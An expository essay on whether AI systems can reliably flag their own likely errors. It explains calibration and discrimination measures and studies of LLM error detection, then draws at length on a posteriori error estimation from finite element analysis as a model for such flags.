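# Can AI systems reliably flag where their own outputs are likely wrong?

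## What would make an error flag reliable?

An error flag marks one of a system's own outputs as likely to be wrong. It can be a number, a sentence of doubt or a note attached to finished work. People want flags from artificial intelligence (AI) systems because those systems make mistakes and now produce more than anyone can read. With reliable flags, a person could check only the marked outputs, provided the unmarked ones are mostly right. The danger is a *confident error*, a wrong output that the system rates as very likely to be right.

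Most of these systems use a language model, a program that computes, for a given text, the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run a program, search files or send a message. The result is returned to the model as more text, and the model continues until the job ends. An agent's output may therefore be a whole piece of work, such as a changed program or a report, produced over hundreds of steps.

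### Why review is scarce

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's language model, Claude, to rewrite Bun in the programming language Rust. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript, owned by Anthropic, and had 535,496 lines of code in another language, Zig. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising, and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year by hand. The change added just over a million lines. Reading them once, at two seconds a line for eight hours a day, would take one person about 70 days.

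Sumner relied on other checks. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. A test suite ran about a million automatic checks on the result. Sumner also read a good deal of the new code beside the old, and checked whether the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies. Even so, 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now did not) got through, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which a human reader could easily miss too. Bun was also a favourable case, because the old program and its tests already defined what a right answer was, and most work has no such reference.

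Scientists report a similar bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of specialised scientific models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. *AI in Science* concludes that the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. These are the scientists' own estimates, in a study led largely from Google, so the exact hours deserve some caution. Still, a growing backlog is what one would expect if hypotheses become easier to produce but not to test.

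### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a number meant to express the chance that an output is right. Language models already compute a probability for each token, so producing a score takes little extra computation. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684. Long answers get low products simply because they are long, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.88 here.

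A user can also ask the model to state its confidence and get a reply such as "I am 80% sure". In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) have the model answer a question, then ask it whether that answer is correct, Yes or No. Their score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so if "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. The model's behaviour can also signal possible error, as when it hedges, refuses to answer, or gives a different answer when asked the same question again.

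Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating these signals as interchangeable. A model can have sensible token probabilities and badly inflated stated confidence, or the reverse. The difference matters because a person using a chatbot normally sees only the text. The next program in a chain of agents also normally receives only the text, and an overconfident mistake at one step feeds into the next.

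### Calibration and discrimination

The usefulness of a confidence score depends on two properties. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give wrong outputs lower scores than right ones. Measuring either requires a batch of past outputs already marked as correct or incorrect. This is straightforward for maths problems and code with tests. It is harder for essays and research plans, where many different outputs would be acceptable, because researchers have not settled what "correct" should mean or what the confidence should refer to.

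In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, the model gives 50 a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of those are right.

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

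ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total, and the sum runs over the bins. The 0.9 bin has an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1, and the 0.6 bin has no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05.

The *Brier score* is calculated from individual answers rather than bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared difference between that value and the confidence, so lower scores are better. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so confident errors raise the score much more than confident right answers do. The score for the 100 answers is 0.205.

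The standard measure of discrimination is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, there are 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs, the wrong answer does in 300, and the other 1,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 1,300 out of 2,100, or 0.62.

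The confidence scores can change while the answers stay the same. In one version, the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, which is its overall accuracy. In another, it halves each original score.

| Scores given to the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 or 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.306 | 0.62 |

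The constant score has the best ECE but contains no information about any single answer. The Brier score penalises it, though only slightly here. Halving the scores ruins calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Xie and colleagues found the same combination of good ranking and poor calibration in several open models.

What counts as a good AUROC depends on the use, and 0.8 is far too low for discarding a model's errors while keeping its correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published values for factual question answering and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To get the error rate down to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, the model also had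 to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at about 0.95 or higher. The exact percentages depend on the shape of the simulated scores, because AUROC averages over every pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and two signals with the same AUROC can perform quite differently on the answers they rate most suspicious.

### A thousand outputs and 150 reviews

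Suppose a system has produced 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong, and the people responsible can check only 150, a limit called the *review budget*.

Suppose also that the system gives every output a 10% chance of error. These scores are perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the outputs are wrong, but they are useless for choosing what to review. All 1,000 outputs tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the reviewers would be choosing at random. On average, their 150 checks would find 15 of the wrong outputs and leave 85 in place. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6, and distinguish knowing the average error rate from knowing which instances are errors.

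A badly calibrated system can do far better. Suppose it assigns a 2% chance of error to each of the 100 wrong outputs and 1% to each of the 900 right ones. The estimates for the wrong outputs are far too low, but they are all higher than those for the right ones, so reviewers who start with the highest figures will find every wrong output in their first 100 checks. The ECE is 0.107 if each of the two scores has its own bin and 0.089 if they share one, because the measure has a known weakness: its result depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

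The absurd numbers would still do damage, because they add up to 11 expected errors in the whole batch, and a manager who believed them might decide that no review was necessary. Calibration helps to set the review budget and to judge how much risk remains after it is spent. It also matters when there is no review and someone must use or drop a single output based on its score.

Specialists disagree about which property to put first. Yona and colleagues recommend giving priority to discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) also evaluates signals by AUROC, because the scale of stated confidence is often off even when the ranking is informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment than a measure of calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. For choosing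 which 150 of 1,000 outputs to check, Yona and colleagues have the better case, because a fixed budget goes to the outputs ranked most likely to be wrong. However, developers do not routinely report either property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

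### Detecting, locating and correcting

So far, a flag has meant only that an output is probably wrong. Locating the error within the output is a separate ability, and so is correcting it. The reviewers in the example use flags to choose which 150 outputs to open. If the system also located the error, each check would be faster, because a doubtful line takes less time to examine than a doubtful file. If the system corrected the error, the reviewers could in principle skip the check, but only if something other than the system's own report confirmed that the correction worked.

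A system does not seem to need to detect a fault before it can locate it, or locate it before it can correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately on 500 school mathematics problems. The models were already old at the time, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, but produced the right answer for 43 of the 148 when asked to verify and correct its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and corrected 45. A likely explanation is that a model asked to correct itself often just solves the problem again, and sometimes gets the right answer without having identified any fault.

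Li's detection figures count only how many wrong solutions each model recognised, so a model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, designed a test that such a model fails. They used pairs of medical notes that differ in one sentence, which is wrong in one note and correct in the other. A model gets credit only if it flags the note with the error and accepts the other. Random guessing achieves this for about 25% of pairs, and 13 of 15 open models did worse.

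The same models had looked acceptable on F1, a common score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct. On balanced data, a model that flags every note catches all the errors and is right half the time, which gives it an F1 of 0.67 but a score of zero on pairs. Zhang and Beheshti also compared the evidence the models cited with the sentence that had changed. In most cases where a model flagged both notes, it had cited the right sentence in the faulty one, so it had found where the error was but could not tell the error from its correction.

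Newer and larger models have trouble with all of this too. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, some of them faulty. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading commercial models in late 2025. They had to judge whether a solution was correct, name the first wrong step and propose a repair. None of the commercial models reached 65% on the yes-or-no judgement. The models did worse at naming the step and the type of error, and markedly worse still at proposing repairs. They could often explain why a change was necessary without turning the explanation into a usable next step. Some of the labels for the first wrong step may be wrong, because another language model, GPT-4o, supplied them. The models were also judging solutions given to them, which is not quite the same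 as judging their own.

### Judging an answer when the true one is unknown

Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics concerned with computing approximate solutions, has for decades had methods for estimating error when the exact answer is unknown. Engineers who calculate the stress in a bridge or the flow of air over a wing have no exact solution to compare with, but they can put their approximate solution back into the equation and see what is left over, which is called the *residual*. For example, if the equation is x² = 2 and the approximate answer is 1.4, the residual is 2 − 1.4² = 0.04, which anyone can work out without knowing the square root of 2. Algebra then shows that 1.4 is off by at most 0.0143; the true error is 0.0142. An *a posteriori error estimate* does the same for much harder equations, using only the approximate solution and the data of the problem. For many of those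 equations, mathematicians have proved that the error is small whenever the estimate is small (a *reliability bound*) and large whenever the estimate is large (an *efficiency bound*). A language model's confidence score comes with no comparable proof about its next answer, even if it has been accurate on past ones.

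## How does numerical analysis bound an error it cannot see?

For x² = 2, a line of algebra turned the residual into a limit on the error. Differential equations take more work because the unknown is a function rather than a number, but the analyst again computes the residual and proves how large the error could be, given that residual. The theory is most mature for the *finite element method*, which engineers commonly use to compute stresses and temperatures.

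### A string under load

Suppose a string runs between two fixed points, x = 0 and x = 1, and a load f pushes on it. In suitable units its displacement u satisfies

−u″ = f, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

where u″ is the second derivative of u. Under an even load, f = 1, the exact shape is the parabola u = x(1 − x)/2. Most practical problems have no such formula. This one does, so the true error is available for comparison.

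The finite element method cuts the interval into pieces of width h, called elements, and looks for an approximation u_h that is a straight line on each piece. The unknowns are the heights at the nodes, the points where elements meet. A chain of straight lines cannot satisfy −u″ = 1 directly, because its second derivative is zero inside every element. The method therefore works with an integrated form of the equation. Multiplying by a test function v that vanishes at both ends, and integrating by parts, gives

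∫ u′v′ dx = ∫ f v dx

The exact solution satisfies this for every such v. The method requires u_h to satisfy it only for those v that are straight on each element. With h = 1/4 there are three interior nodes, and each gives an equation in which twice the node's height minus the heights of its two neighbours equals h², or 1/16. Solving these equations gives heights of 3/32, 1/8 and 3/32.

Those heights are exact, which is a special property of this one-dimensional equation. The error lies between the nodes, where the straight lines run below the curve. At x = 1/8, for example, the true displacement is 7/128 and the approximate one is 6/128. Analysts usually summarize the error e = u − u_h in one number with the *energy norm*, which here is the square root of ∫ (e′)² dx. It measures errors in slope rather than height, which suits engineers because stress depends on slopes. In the formulas below,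 ‖g‖ means the square root of ∫ g² dx, so the energy error is ‖e′‖.

### From the residual to a guaranteed bound

The residual inside an element is r = f + u_h″. Since u_h is straight there, u_h″ is zero and r equals the load, 1. The residual is in units of load and the error is in units of slope, so a residual of 1 does not mean an error of 1. We need a proof to convert the residual into a bound on the error.

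Inside each element the error satisfies −e″ = r, and it is zero at the nodes. Multiplying by e and integrating gives

‖e′‖² = ∫ r e dx

A function that starts and ends at zero on a short interval cannot be large unless its slope is large too. The Poincaré inequality makes this exact: on an interval of width h, ‖e‖ is at most (h/π)‖e′‖. The π comes from the worst case, which is half a sine wave. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the integral of a product, then gives ∫ r e dx ≤ ‖r‖ ‖e‖ ≤ (h/π) ‖r‖ ‖e′‖. Dividing by ‖e′‖ leaves

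‖e′‖ ≤ (h/π) ‖r‖

This is a reliability bound, and its right-hand side does not contain the exact solution. For f = 1, the estimate is h/π and the true error is h/√12. At h = 1/4, these are 0.0796 and 0.0722. The *effectivity index*, the estimate divided by the true error, is about 1.10 for every h.

An estimator can be reliable simply by exaggerating, so a useful one also needs an efficiency bound. For the string, the proof replaces the load on each element by its average there, f̄, and tests the equation with a parabola that vanishes at both ends of the element. The result is

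(h/π) ‖r‖ ≤ 1.11 ‖e′‖ + 2.11 (h/π) ‖f − f̄‖

The last part is the *data oscillation*, which measures how much the load varies within each element. When the load is even, this part is zero and the estimate can exceed the true error by at most 11%.

The oscillation term is needed because a rapidly varying load can produce a large residual but almost no error. For f = sin(1000πx) with h = 1/4, the pushes up and down nearly cancel, so the string barely moves. The true energy error is about 0.0002, but the estimate is about 0.056, roughly 250 times too high. Kreuzer and Veeser (2021), in *Oscillation in a posteriori error estimation*, observe that such terms usually spoil the relationship between error and estimator, because the error does not bound them. They devised a version of the oscillation that is bounded by the error on any mesh. With the classical version, the usual remedy is a finer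 mesh, since for smooth data the oscillation shrinks faster than the error.

### Local indicators and the global estimate

The square of the global estimate is the sum of the squared indicators, one for each element. The indicator for element K is η_K = (h/π)‖r‖_K, where the subscript means that the integral covers only K. In the example with h = 1/4, each of the four indicators is 0.0398, and the true error on each element is 0.0361.

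In *On a posteriori error estimation strategies for elliptic problems*, Vejchodský (2005) explains that the local indicators show which elements to make smaller and the global estimator shows when to stop. Inaccurate indicators that take little computation are often good enough for choosing elements, because small changes in the mesh have little effect on the quality of the solution. Rules such as Dörfler marking use only the local indicators to pick which elements to refine. Stopping at a prescribed tolerance, however, requires a guaranteed upper bound on the error.

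In two or three dimensions, an element's indicator does not give the error in that element. *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations* (Chamoin and Legoll, 2021) splits the error in any region into a part that arises there and a part transported from elsewhere, known as *pollution*. A badly resolved corner can make the solution wrong in an element some distance away, even if the equation holds almost perfectly there. The usual theorems guarantee efficiency locally, so a large indicator, after allowing for oscillation, proves that there is an error in or near the element. Because reliability holds only for the total error, one small indicator does not prove that the error in its element is small, but if all of them are small, the whole solution is good.

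The energy norm also counts an error equally wherever it occurs. Someone who needs only one number from the solution, such as the stress at a bolt, can use dual weighted residuals, which weight each local residual by its effect on that number.

### Where the theory came from, and its main families

The term "a posteriori error estimator" goes back to Alexander Ostrowski in 1940, according to Vejchodský, but the finite element theory dates from the late 1970s. Babuška and Rheinboldt (1978), in *Error estimates for adaptive finite element computations*, started from a practical complaint: users chose their meshes, and judged the results, from incomplete and often conflicting experience with similar problems. Their main theorem bounds the error from both sides:

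D₁ η ≤ error ≤ D₂ η

Here η combines local quantities, each of which comes from a small auxiliary problem on a small patch of the domain that a computer can solve approximately. The constants D₁ and D₂ depend on the equation and the family of meshes allowed, but not on the particular mesh or solution. Finding the best constants was an open problem at the time. Another of their papers from the same year, *A-posteriori error estimates for the finite element method*, worked out estimates for one-dimensional model problems as h goes to zero.

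*Residual estimators* come directly from this work. In two dimensions the residual has a second part, because the slope of the approximate solution jumps from one element to the next, and the exact solution normally has no such jumps. The estimator adds the squared residuals inside the elements to the squared jumps across their edges, with weights that depend on element size. This takes very little computation, but bounding the error also requires multiplying by a constant that Chamoin and Legoll describe as usually unknown. According to Vejchodský, the constant can be obtained either from theory, which leads to gross overestimation, or from numerical experiments, which do not guarantee an upper bound.

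*Recovery estimators* smooth the slopes of the approximate solution and treat the difference between the smoothed and original slopes as the error. Olgierd Zienkiewicz and Jian Zhong Zhu introduced the best-known version, which is popular with engineers because it is easy to add to any program. On the string with h = 1/4, the four slopes are 3/8, 1/8, −1/8 and −3/8. Averaging neighbouring slopes at the nodes and extending the resulting line to both ends gives 1/2 − x. This is the exact slope, so the estimate equals the true error. But the smoothing uses neither the load nor the equation, and Vejchodský calls this independence from the problem both the strength and the weakness of the approach.

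*Equilibrated-flux estimators* use the load in full. For the string, the analyst constructs a function q that balances the load exactly, so that −q′ = f, and compares it with the approximate slope. The exact slope u′ also balances the load, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖q − u_h′‖² = ‖e′‖² + ‖q − u′‖²

The left side can be computed and is never smaller than the squared error, so the bound is guaranteed and has no unknown constant. With f = 1, any q = c − x works. At h = 1/4, c = 0.5 gives the exact error, 0.0722, while c = 0.55 gives 0.0878, a looser but still valid bound. In two or three dimensions, building q means solving many small local problems, so these estimators require more computation.

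Carstensen, Bartels and Klose (2001), in *An experimental survey of a posteriori Courant finite element error control*, compared the families of error estimators on an L-shaped region, where the inner corner makes the solution hard to approximate. The goal was a relative error of at most 10%, which the true error reached on a mesh with 1,473 unknowns. Their residual estimator, whose constant was known for these meshes, gave a guaranteed bound but overestimated the error by up to a factor of ten, so a user who relied on it would have continued to more than 20,000 unknowns. An averaging estimator, of the recovery type, met the goal on the right mesh but gave no guarantee. The equilibrium estimator gave a guaranteed bound and needed only one more refinement than the true error did. They recommend using estimators that take little computation while the mesh is clearly too coarse, then a guaranteed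 one that takes more computation at the end. In their example, the residual estimator would have required more computation overall because it led to so much unnecessary refinement.

An error estimator that does well on one kind of problem may still do badly on another. In *Numerical comparison of several a posteriori error estimators for 2D stress analysis*, Beckers, Zhong and Maunder (1993) tested estimators on a loaded beam whose exact solution is known. They refined a uniform mesh three times, first with four-node elements and then with eight-node elements, which represent the solution more accurately. Two of the recovery estimators differed only in how they smoothed the stresses. One used a full projection, and the other used a shortcut called lumped mass, which needs less computation. The table gives the effectivity indices for both.

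| Smoothing method | Four-node elements, coarsest to finest mesh | Eight-node elements, coarsest to finest mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Full projection | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.06 to 0.03 |
| Lumped mass | 1.11 to 1.02 | 11.8 to 33.8 |

With four-node elements, both estimators look excellent and improve as the mesh gets finer. With eight-node elements, one misses at least 94% of the error, the other overstates it more than tenfold, and both get worse as the mesh gets finer. A user could not have foreseen these failures from the four-node results.

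### An estimate of zero for a large error

A natural way to check a computed answer is to compute it again more carefully and see how much it changes. For finite elements, this means halving h and comparing the two solutions. This works very well on the string with an even load, where the solutions for h = 1/4 and h = 1/8 differ by 0.0625 in the energy norm. Richardson extrapolation, a standard correction, multiplies this difference by 1.155 to allow for the error that remains in the finer solution. This gives 0.0722, which is exactly the true error of the coarser solution.

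Now suppose the load is f = 64π² sin(8πx), so that the exact displacement is u = sin(8πx). This function has four full waves and is zero at every multiple of 1/8. The finite element solution has the exact height at each node, so on the meshes of width 1/4 and 1/8 every node has height zero, and both computed solutions are a flat string. Comparing them gives an estimated error of zero, while the true energy error is 8π/√2, or about 17.8.

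A recovery estimator also gives zero here, because smoothing zero slopes leaves them at zero. The residual bound is nonzero because it uses the load. On the mesh of width 1/4, the bound is about 35.5, twice the true error of 17.8. On the mesh of width 1/8, the error in each element is exactly half a sine wave, the worst case in the Poincaré inequality, so the bound equals the true error, which is again 17.8.

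The comparison fails because it relies on the *saturation assumption*, that the finer solution is closer to the truth by a fixed factor. In symbols, the finer error is at most c times the present error, for some c below 1. If η is the difference between the two solutions, Chamoin and Legoll show that

η/(1 + c) ≤ error ≤ η/√(1 − c²)

The error is at most 1.155 η when c = 0.5, but it can reach 2.3 η when c = 0.9. The upper limit grows without bound as c approaches 1. In the sine example, c is exactly 1 because refining the mesh did not improve the approximation.

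Dörfler and Nochetto (2001), in *Small data oscillation implies the saturation assumption*, found a condition that guarantees the assumption. They compared linear elements with quadratic ones, which use parabolas instead of straight lines on the same mesh. Their theorem gives a constant μ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the shapes of the elements. If the data oscillation is at most μ times the error of the linear solution, then the quadratic error is at most √(1 − μ²) times the linear error. Substituting this factor into the inequality above bounds the true error by η/μ. If μ were 0.1, for example, the bound would be ten times the observed difference. This is loose, but it rules out an estimate of zero for a large error.

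The sine load violates their condition. On the mesh of width 1/4, each element contains one full wave, so the average load is zero and all of the load counts as oscillation. Quadratic elements on that mesh also give a flat string, because the two halves of the wave cancel. The assumption holds once the mesh is fine enough to resolve the load. At h = 1/16, the computed solution zigzags between 1 and −1 and differs from the flat string by 16, close to the true error of 17.8. A user who sees only the two flat solutions cannot tell that one more refinement would give a very different solution.

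Comparing a mesh with its refinement can fail even when there is no oscillation. Dörfler and Nochetto also describe a square with an even load on which both meshes give the same wrong answer. Carstensen, Gallistl and Gedicke (2015), in *Justification of the saturation assumption*, later proved that such cases are very rare. In two dimensions, for the standard model equation, halving the mesh satisfies the saturation assumption up to an oscillation term whenever the coarse mesh has more than one unknown. By then the assumption had been widely used for years, mostly without proof. Ding and Li (2026), in *Polynomial-degree-robust saturation on triangular meshes*, keep the mesh and raise the degree p of the polynomials on each element. If the new degree exceeds p by a fixed proportion, plus three, the error falls by a factor that does not depend on p or the mesh size, again up to an oscillation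 term.

Comparing different methods instead of different meshes leads to a related problem. In *The Estimation of Approximation Error using the Inverse Problem*, Alekseev and Bondarev (2021) estimate errors in simulated supersonic flow from several solutions computed by different algorithms on the same grid. Subtracting one solution from another removes the unknown true solution and leaves the difference between their errors. But adding the same amount to every error leaves these differences unchanged, so they cannot reveal an error that all the solutions share. Their method picks the smallest errors that fit the differences, which amounts to subtracting the average error from each one.

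In one of Alekseev and Bondarev's illustrations, the true errors at a point are 1, −2 and 3. Their average is 2/3, and the method should return each error minus that average, giving reasonable estimates of about 0.33, −2.67 and 2.33. If the true errors were 9, 10 and 11, the same calculation would return −1, 0 and 1, and the effectivity index would be about 0.08. Adding more algorithms helps only if their errors differ. Alekseev and Bondarev warn that the errors can be correlated near shock waves, because the algorithms use similar techniques to keep the calculation stable.

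### What the guarantee depends on

The residual bound for the string succeeded where the comparisons failed, but its proof used three pieces of information that are not always available.

Computing the bound requires knowing the equation. The bound limits the distance between u_h and the exact solution of −u″ = f, whether or not that equation describes the actual string. If someone has entered the wrong load, the error estimate can be tiny even though the prediction is badly wrong.

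Bounding the error also requires a known limit, called a stability constant, on how much error a given residual can produce. In the equation 0.001x = 1, the answer is 1,000, and an approximate answer of 900 leaves a residual of only 0.1. The error is a thousand times the residual, but only someone who knows the coefficient 0.001 can work that out. For the string, converting the residual into an error bound is easy because the energy norm fits the equation. *A posteriori error estimation techniques for non-linear elliptic and parabolic pdes* (Verfürth, 2000) gives the example −εu″ + u = f with a very small ε. Under a standard norm, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows like 1/ε, but a norm adapted to the equation removes the problem. For nonlinear equations, Verfürth also requires that the equation respond stably to small changes near the solution and that the approximate solution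 already be close enough to the true one. The second condition is awkward because the estimate is supposed to establish that closeness.

Finally, the residual must be computed exactly or with a bounded error. Programs usually approximate an integral by sampling the function at a few points. Simpson's rule, for example, uses the two ends and the midpoint of each element. On the mesh of width 1/4, the load 64π² sin(8πx) is zero at all of those points. A program that used Simpson's rule to compute ‖r‖ would get zero, and the guaranteed bound would fail in the same way as the comparison of two meshes. Chamoin and Legoll assume exact integrals and leave out the error from solving the system of equations approximately.

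### Translating the theory to AI outputs

A batch of AI outputs can take the place of the mesh, with each output standing for an element. The local indicator is then the system's stated chance that the output is wrong. Adding these chances gives the number of errors the system predicts for the batch, so the effectivity index becomes

index = predicted errors / actual errors

As before, 1 is ideal and values below 1 mean underestimation. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, the system that gave every output a 10% chance of error has an index of 1. The system whose tiny estimates added up to 11 errors has an index of 0.11, even though it ranked the outputs perfectly. The index measures calibration across the whole batch, not discrimination.

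The comparison is loose in several places. The error in an element can be any size, while many AI outputs are simply right or wrong. If a wrong output counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, a reliability bound with constant C would require the system to give every wrong output at least a 1/C chance of being wrong. With C = 5, every output given less than a 20% chance of being wrong would have to be right. This condition is demanding but meaningful, and it would rule out confident errors. An efficiency bound for single outputs would be nearly useless. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the system would have to give every right output exactly zero chance of being wrong, which it can't do if it is unsure and reports that honestly. Efficiency can hold only on average, for instance if about 30% of the outputs given a 30% chance of being wrong turn out to be wrong.

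Pollution applies more directly to AI systems. If an agent misreads a file at step 3 and reasons correctly from it for the next 200 steps, checking any later step on its own may reveal no error, even though the result is bad. The difficulty with sets of similar solutions also applies. Asking one model the same question ten times shows how much its answers vary, but not whether all ten share a mistake.

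The whole-batch index also doesn't show how error rates differ within the batch. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 outputs come from routine tasks and include 20 errors, while the other 200 come from unfamiliar tasks and include 80. The system again gives every output a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Outputs | Predicted errors | Actual errors | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 routine | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 200 unfamiliar | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
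| All 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The overall index is perfect because the overestimate in one part cancels the underestimate in the other. Numerical analysts have the same problem with their meshes. Beckers and colleagues pointed out that a global index cannot show whether an estimator is reliable for individual elements, and added a second measure, the *uniformity index*, which is the spread of the elements' own indices. This measure has no direct equivalent for right-or-wrong outputs, because a single wrong output has an index equal to its stated chance of error, and the index for a right output would mean dividing by zero. Someone has to sort the outputs into groups first, and the result depends on the grouping. The index of 0.25 would not have appeared if nobody had separated the unfamiliar tasks from the routine ones.

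## How are errors weighted by their effect on the result that matters?

The energy norm and the whole-batch index both count every error equally, even when the user needs only one number from the calculation. In *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation* (2001), Becker and Rannacher describe how to estimate the error in that number. They objected that bounds in a global norm usually involve unknown stability constants and often give no useful limit on this error. Their *dual weighted residual* method multiplies the residual in each element by a weight that measures how strongly a residual there affects the number the user needs.

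### One number from the string

The example is again the string under an even load, −u″ = 1, with four elements of width 1/4. If the user wants only the displacement at x = 1/8, the *quantity of interest* is J(u) = u(1/8). The true value is 7/128 and the computed value is 6/128, so the error in J is 1/128, or about 0.0078.

The weights come from a second equation, the *adjoint problem*, which has J in place of the load. Its solution z satisfies

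∫ v′z′ dx = J(v)

for every function v that vanishes at both ends. With this J, z is the shape of the same string under a single unit push at x = 1/8. It is a lopsided tent, which climbs from zero to 7/64 at x = 1/8 and then falls in a straight line to zero at x = 1. The height z(x) is also the distance that a unit push at x would move the string at 1/8.

The adjoint equation holds for every such v, so it holds for the error e = u − u_h. Putting e in place of v, and then using the original equation to remove u, gives

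J(u) − J(u_h) = ∫ e′z′ dx = ∫ f z dx − ∫ u_h′z′ dx

The right-hand side no longer contains the exact solution. To split it among the elements, the analyst uses the fact that u_h satisfies the integrated equation for every function z_h that is straight on each element. Subtracting such a function from z therefore changes nothing. If z_h agrees with z at the nodes, integrating by parts on each element gives

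J(u) − J(u_h) = Σ ∫ r (z − z_h) dx

where the sum runs over the elements, r is the residual and z − z_h is the weight. This is an identity, so with the exact z it gives the error itself, including its sign.

On the last three elements z is straight, so the weight z − z_h is zero. On the first element the weight forms a triangle with base 1/4 and height 1/16. Since r = 1, this element contributes the triangle's area, 1/128, which is the whole error in J.

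The energy error is the same on all four elements, so a program that used it to choose which elements to refine would refine all of them. Halving only the first element puts a node at x = 1/8 and makes the computed value exact, because the computed heights at the nodes are exact for this equation. Halving the other three elements leaves the computed value at 6/128.

Engineers use the method on much harder problems. In *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations*, Rannacher computed the drag on a cylinder in a channel of slowly flowing liquid. On four meshes with 984 to 7,680 unknowns, the estimated error in the drag was about 1.3 to 2.1 times the true error. The flow equations are nonlinear, but the adjoint problem is always linear, so solving it adds relatively little computation.

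### The adjoint is unknown too

For the string, a formula gives z. In most problems z is as unknown as u, and the program has to approximate it.

The approximation of z has to come from a richer set of functions than u_h does, so solving the adjoint problem on the mesh already in use doesn't work. On the string, this gives a z_h that is straight on every element. Subtracting its straight-line version leaves a weight of zero everywhere, so the estimate is zero although the error is 1/128. *A Note on the Reliability of Goal-Oriented Error Estimates* (2025) describes this failure as well known.

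Quadratic elements on the same mesh are one such set. On the first element of the string, they replace the tent, which has height 4/64, with a parabola of height 3/64. Both have area 1/128, so the estimate is exact. This is partly luck, because the exact u is also a parabola.

Solving the adjoint in a richer space takes a lot of computation on a large problem, so many programs solve it with the simple elements and then fit smooth curves through the result. Rannacher's drag calculation did this. Some researchers now train neural networks to approximate the adjoint. On the string, fitting one parabola to each pair of neighbouring elements gives an estimate of 1/192, two thirds of the true error. Half of that estimate comes from the second element, which has no effect on J.

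### A bound that depends on a better solution

For a linear problem, the estimate from a richer space simplifies to J(u₂) − J(u_h), where u₂ is the solution that the richer space would give. So the method is a comparison of two solutions after all, although it never has to compute u₂, and it also shows how much each element contributes. It therefore needs a saturation assumption, this time for the quantity of interest alone:

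|J(u) − J(u₂)| ≤ b |J(u) − J(u_h)|, for some b below 1

The estimate differs from the true error by J(u) − J(u₂), which is at most b times the true error. Dividing by the true error gives

1 − b ≤ effectivity index ≤ 1 + b

In *Two-side a posteriori error estimates for the DWR method*, Endtmayer, Langer and Wick (2018) proved this for nonlinear equations and nonlinear quantities of interest too. With b = 0.5, the true error is at most twice the estimate.

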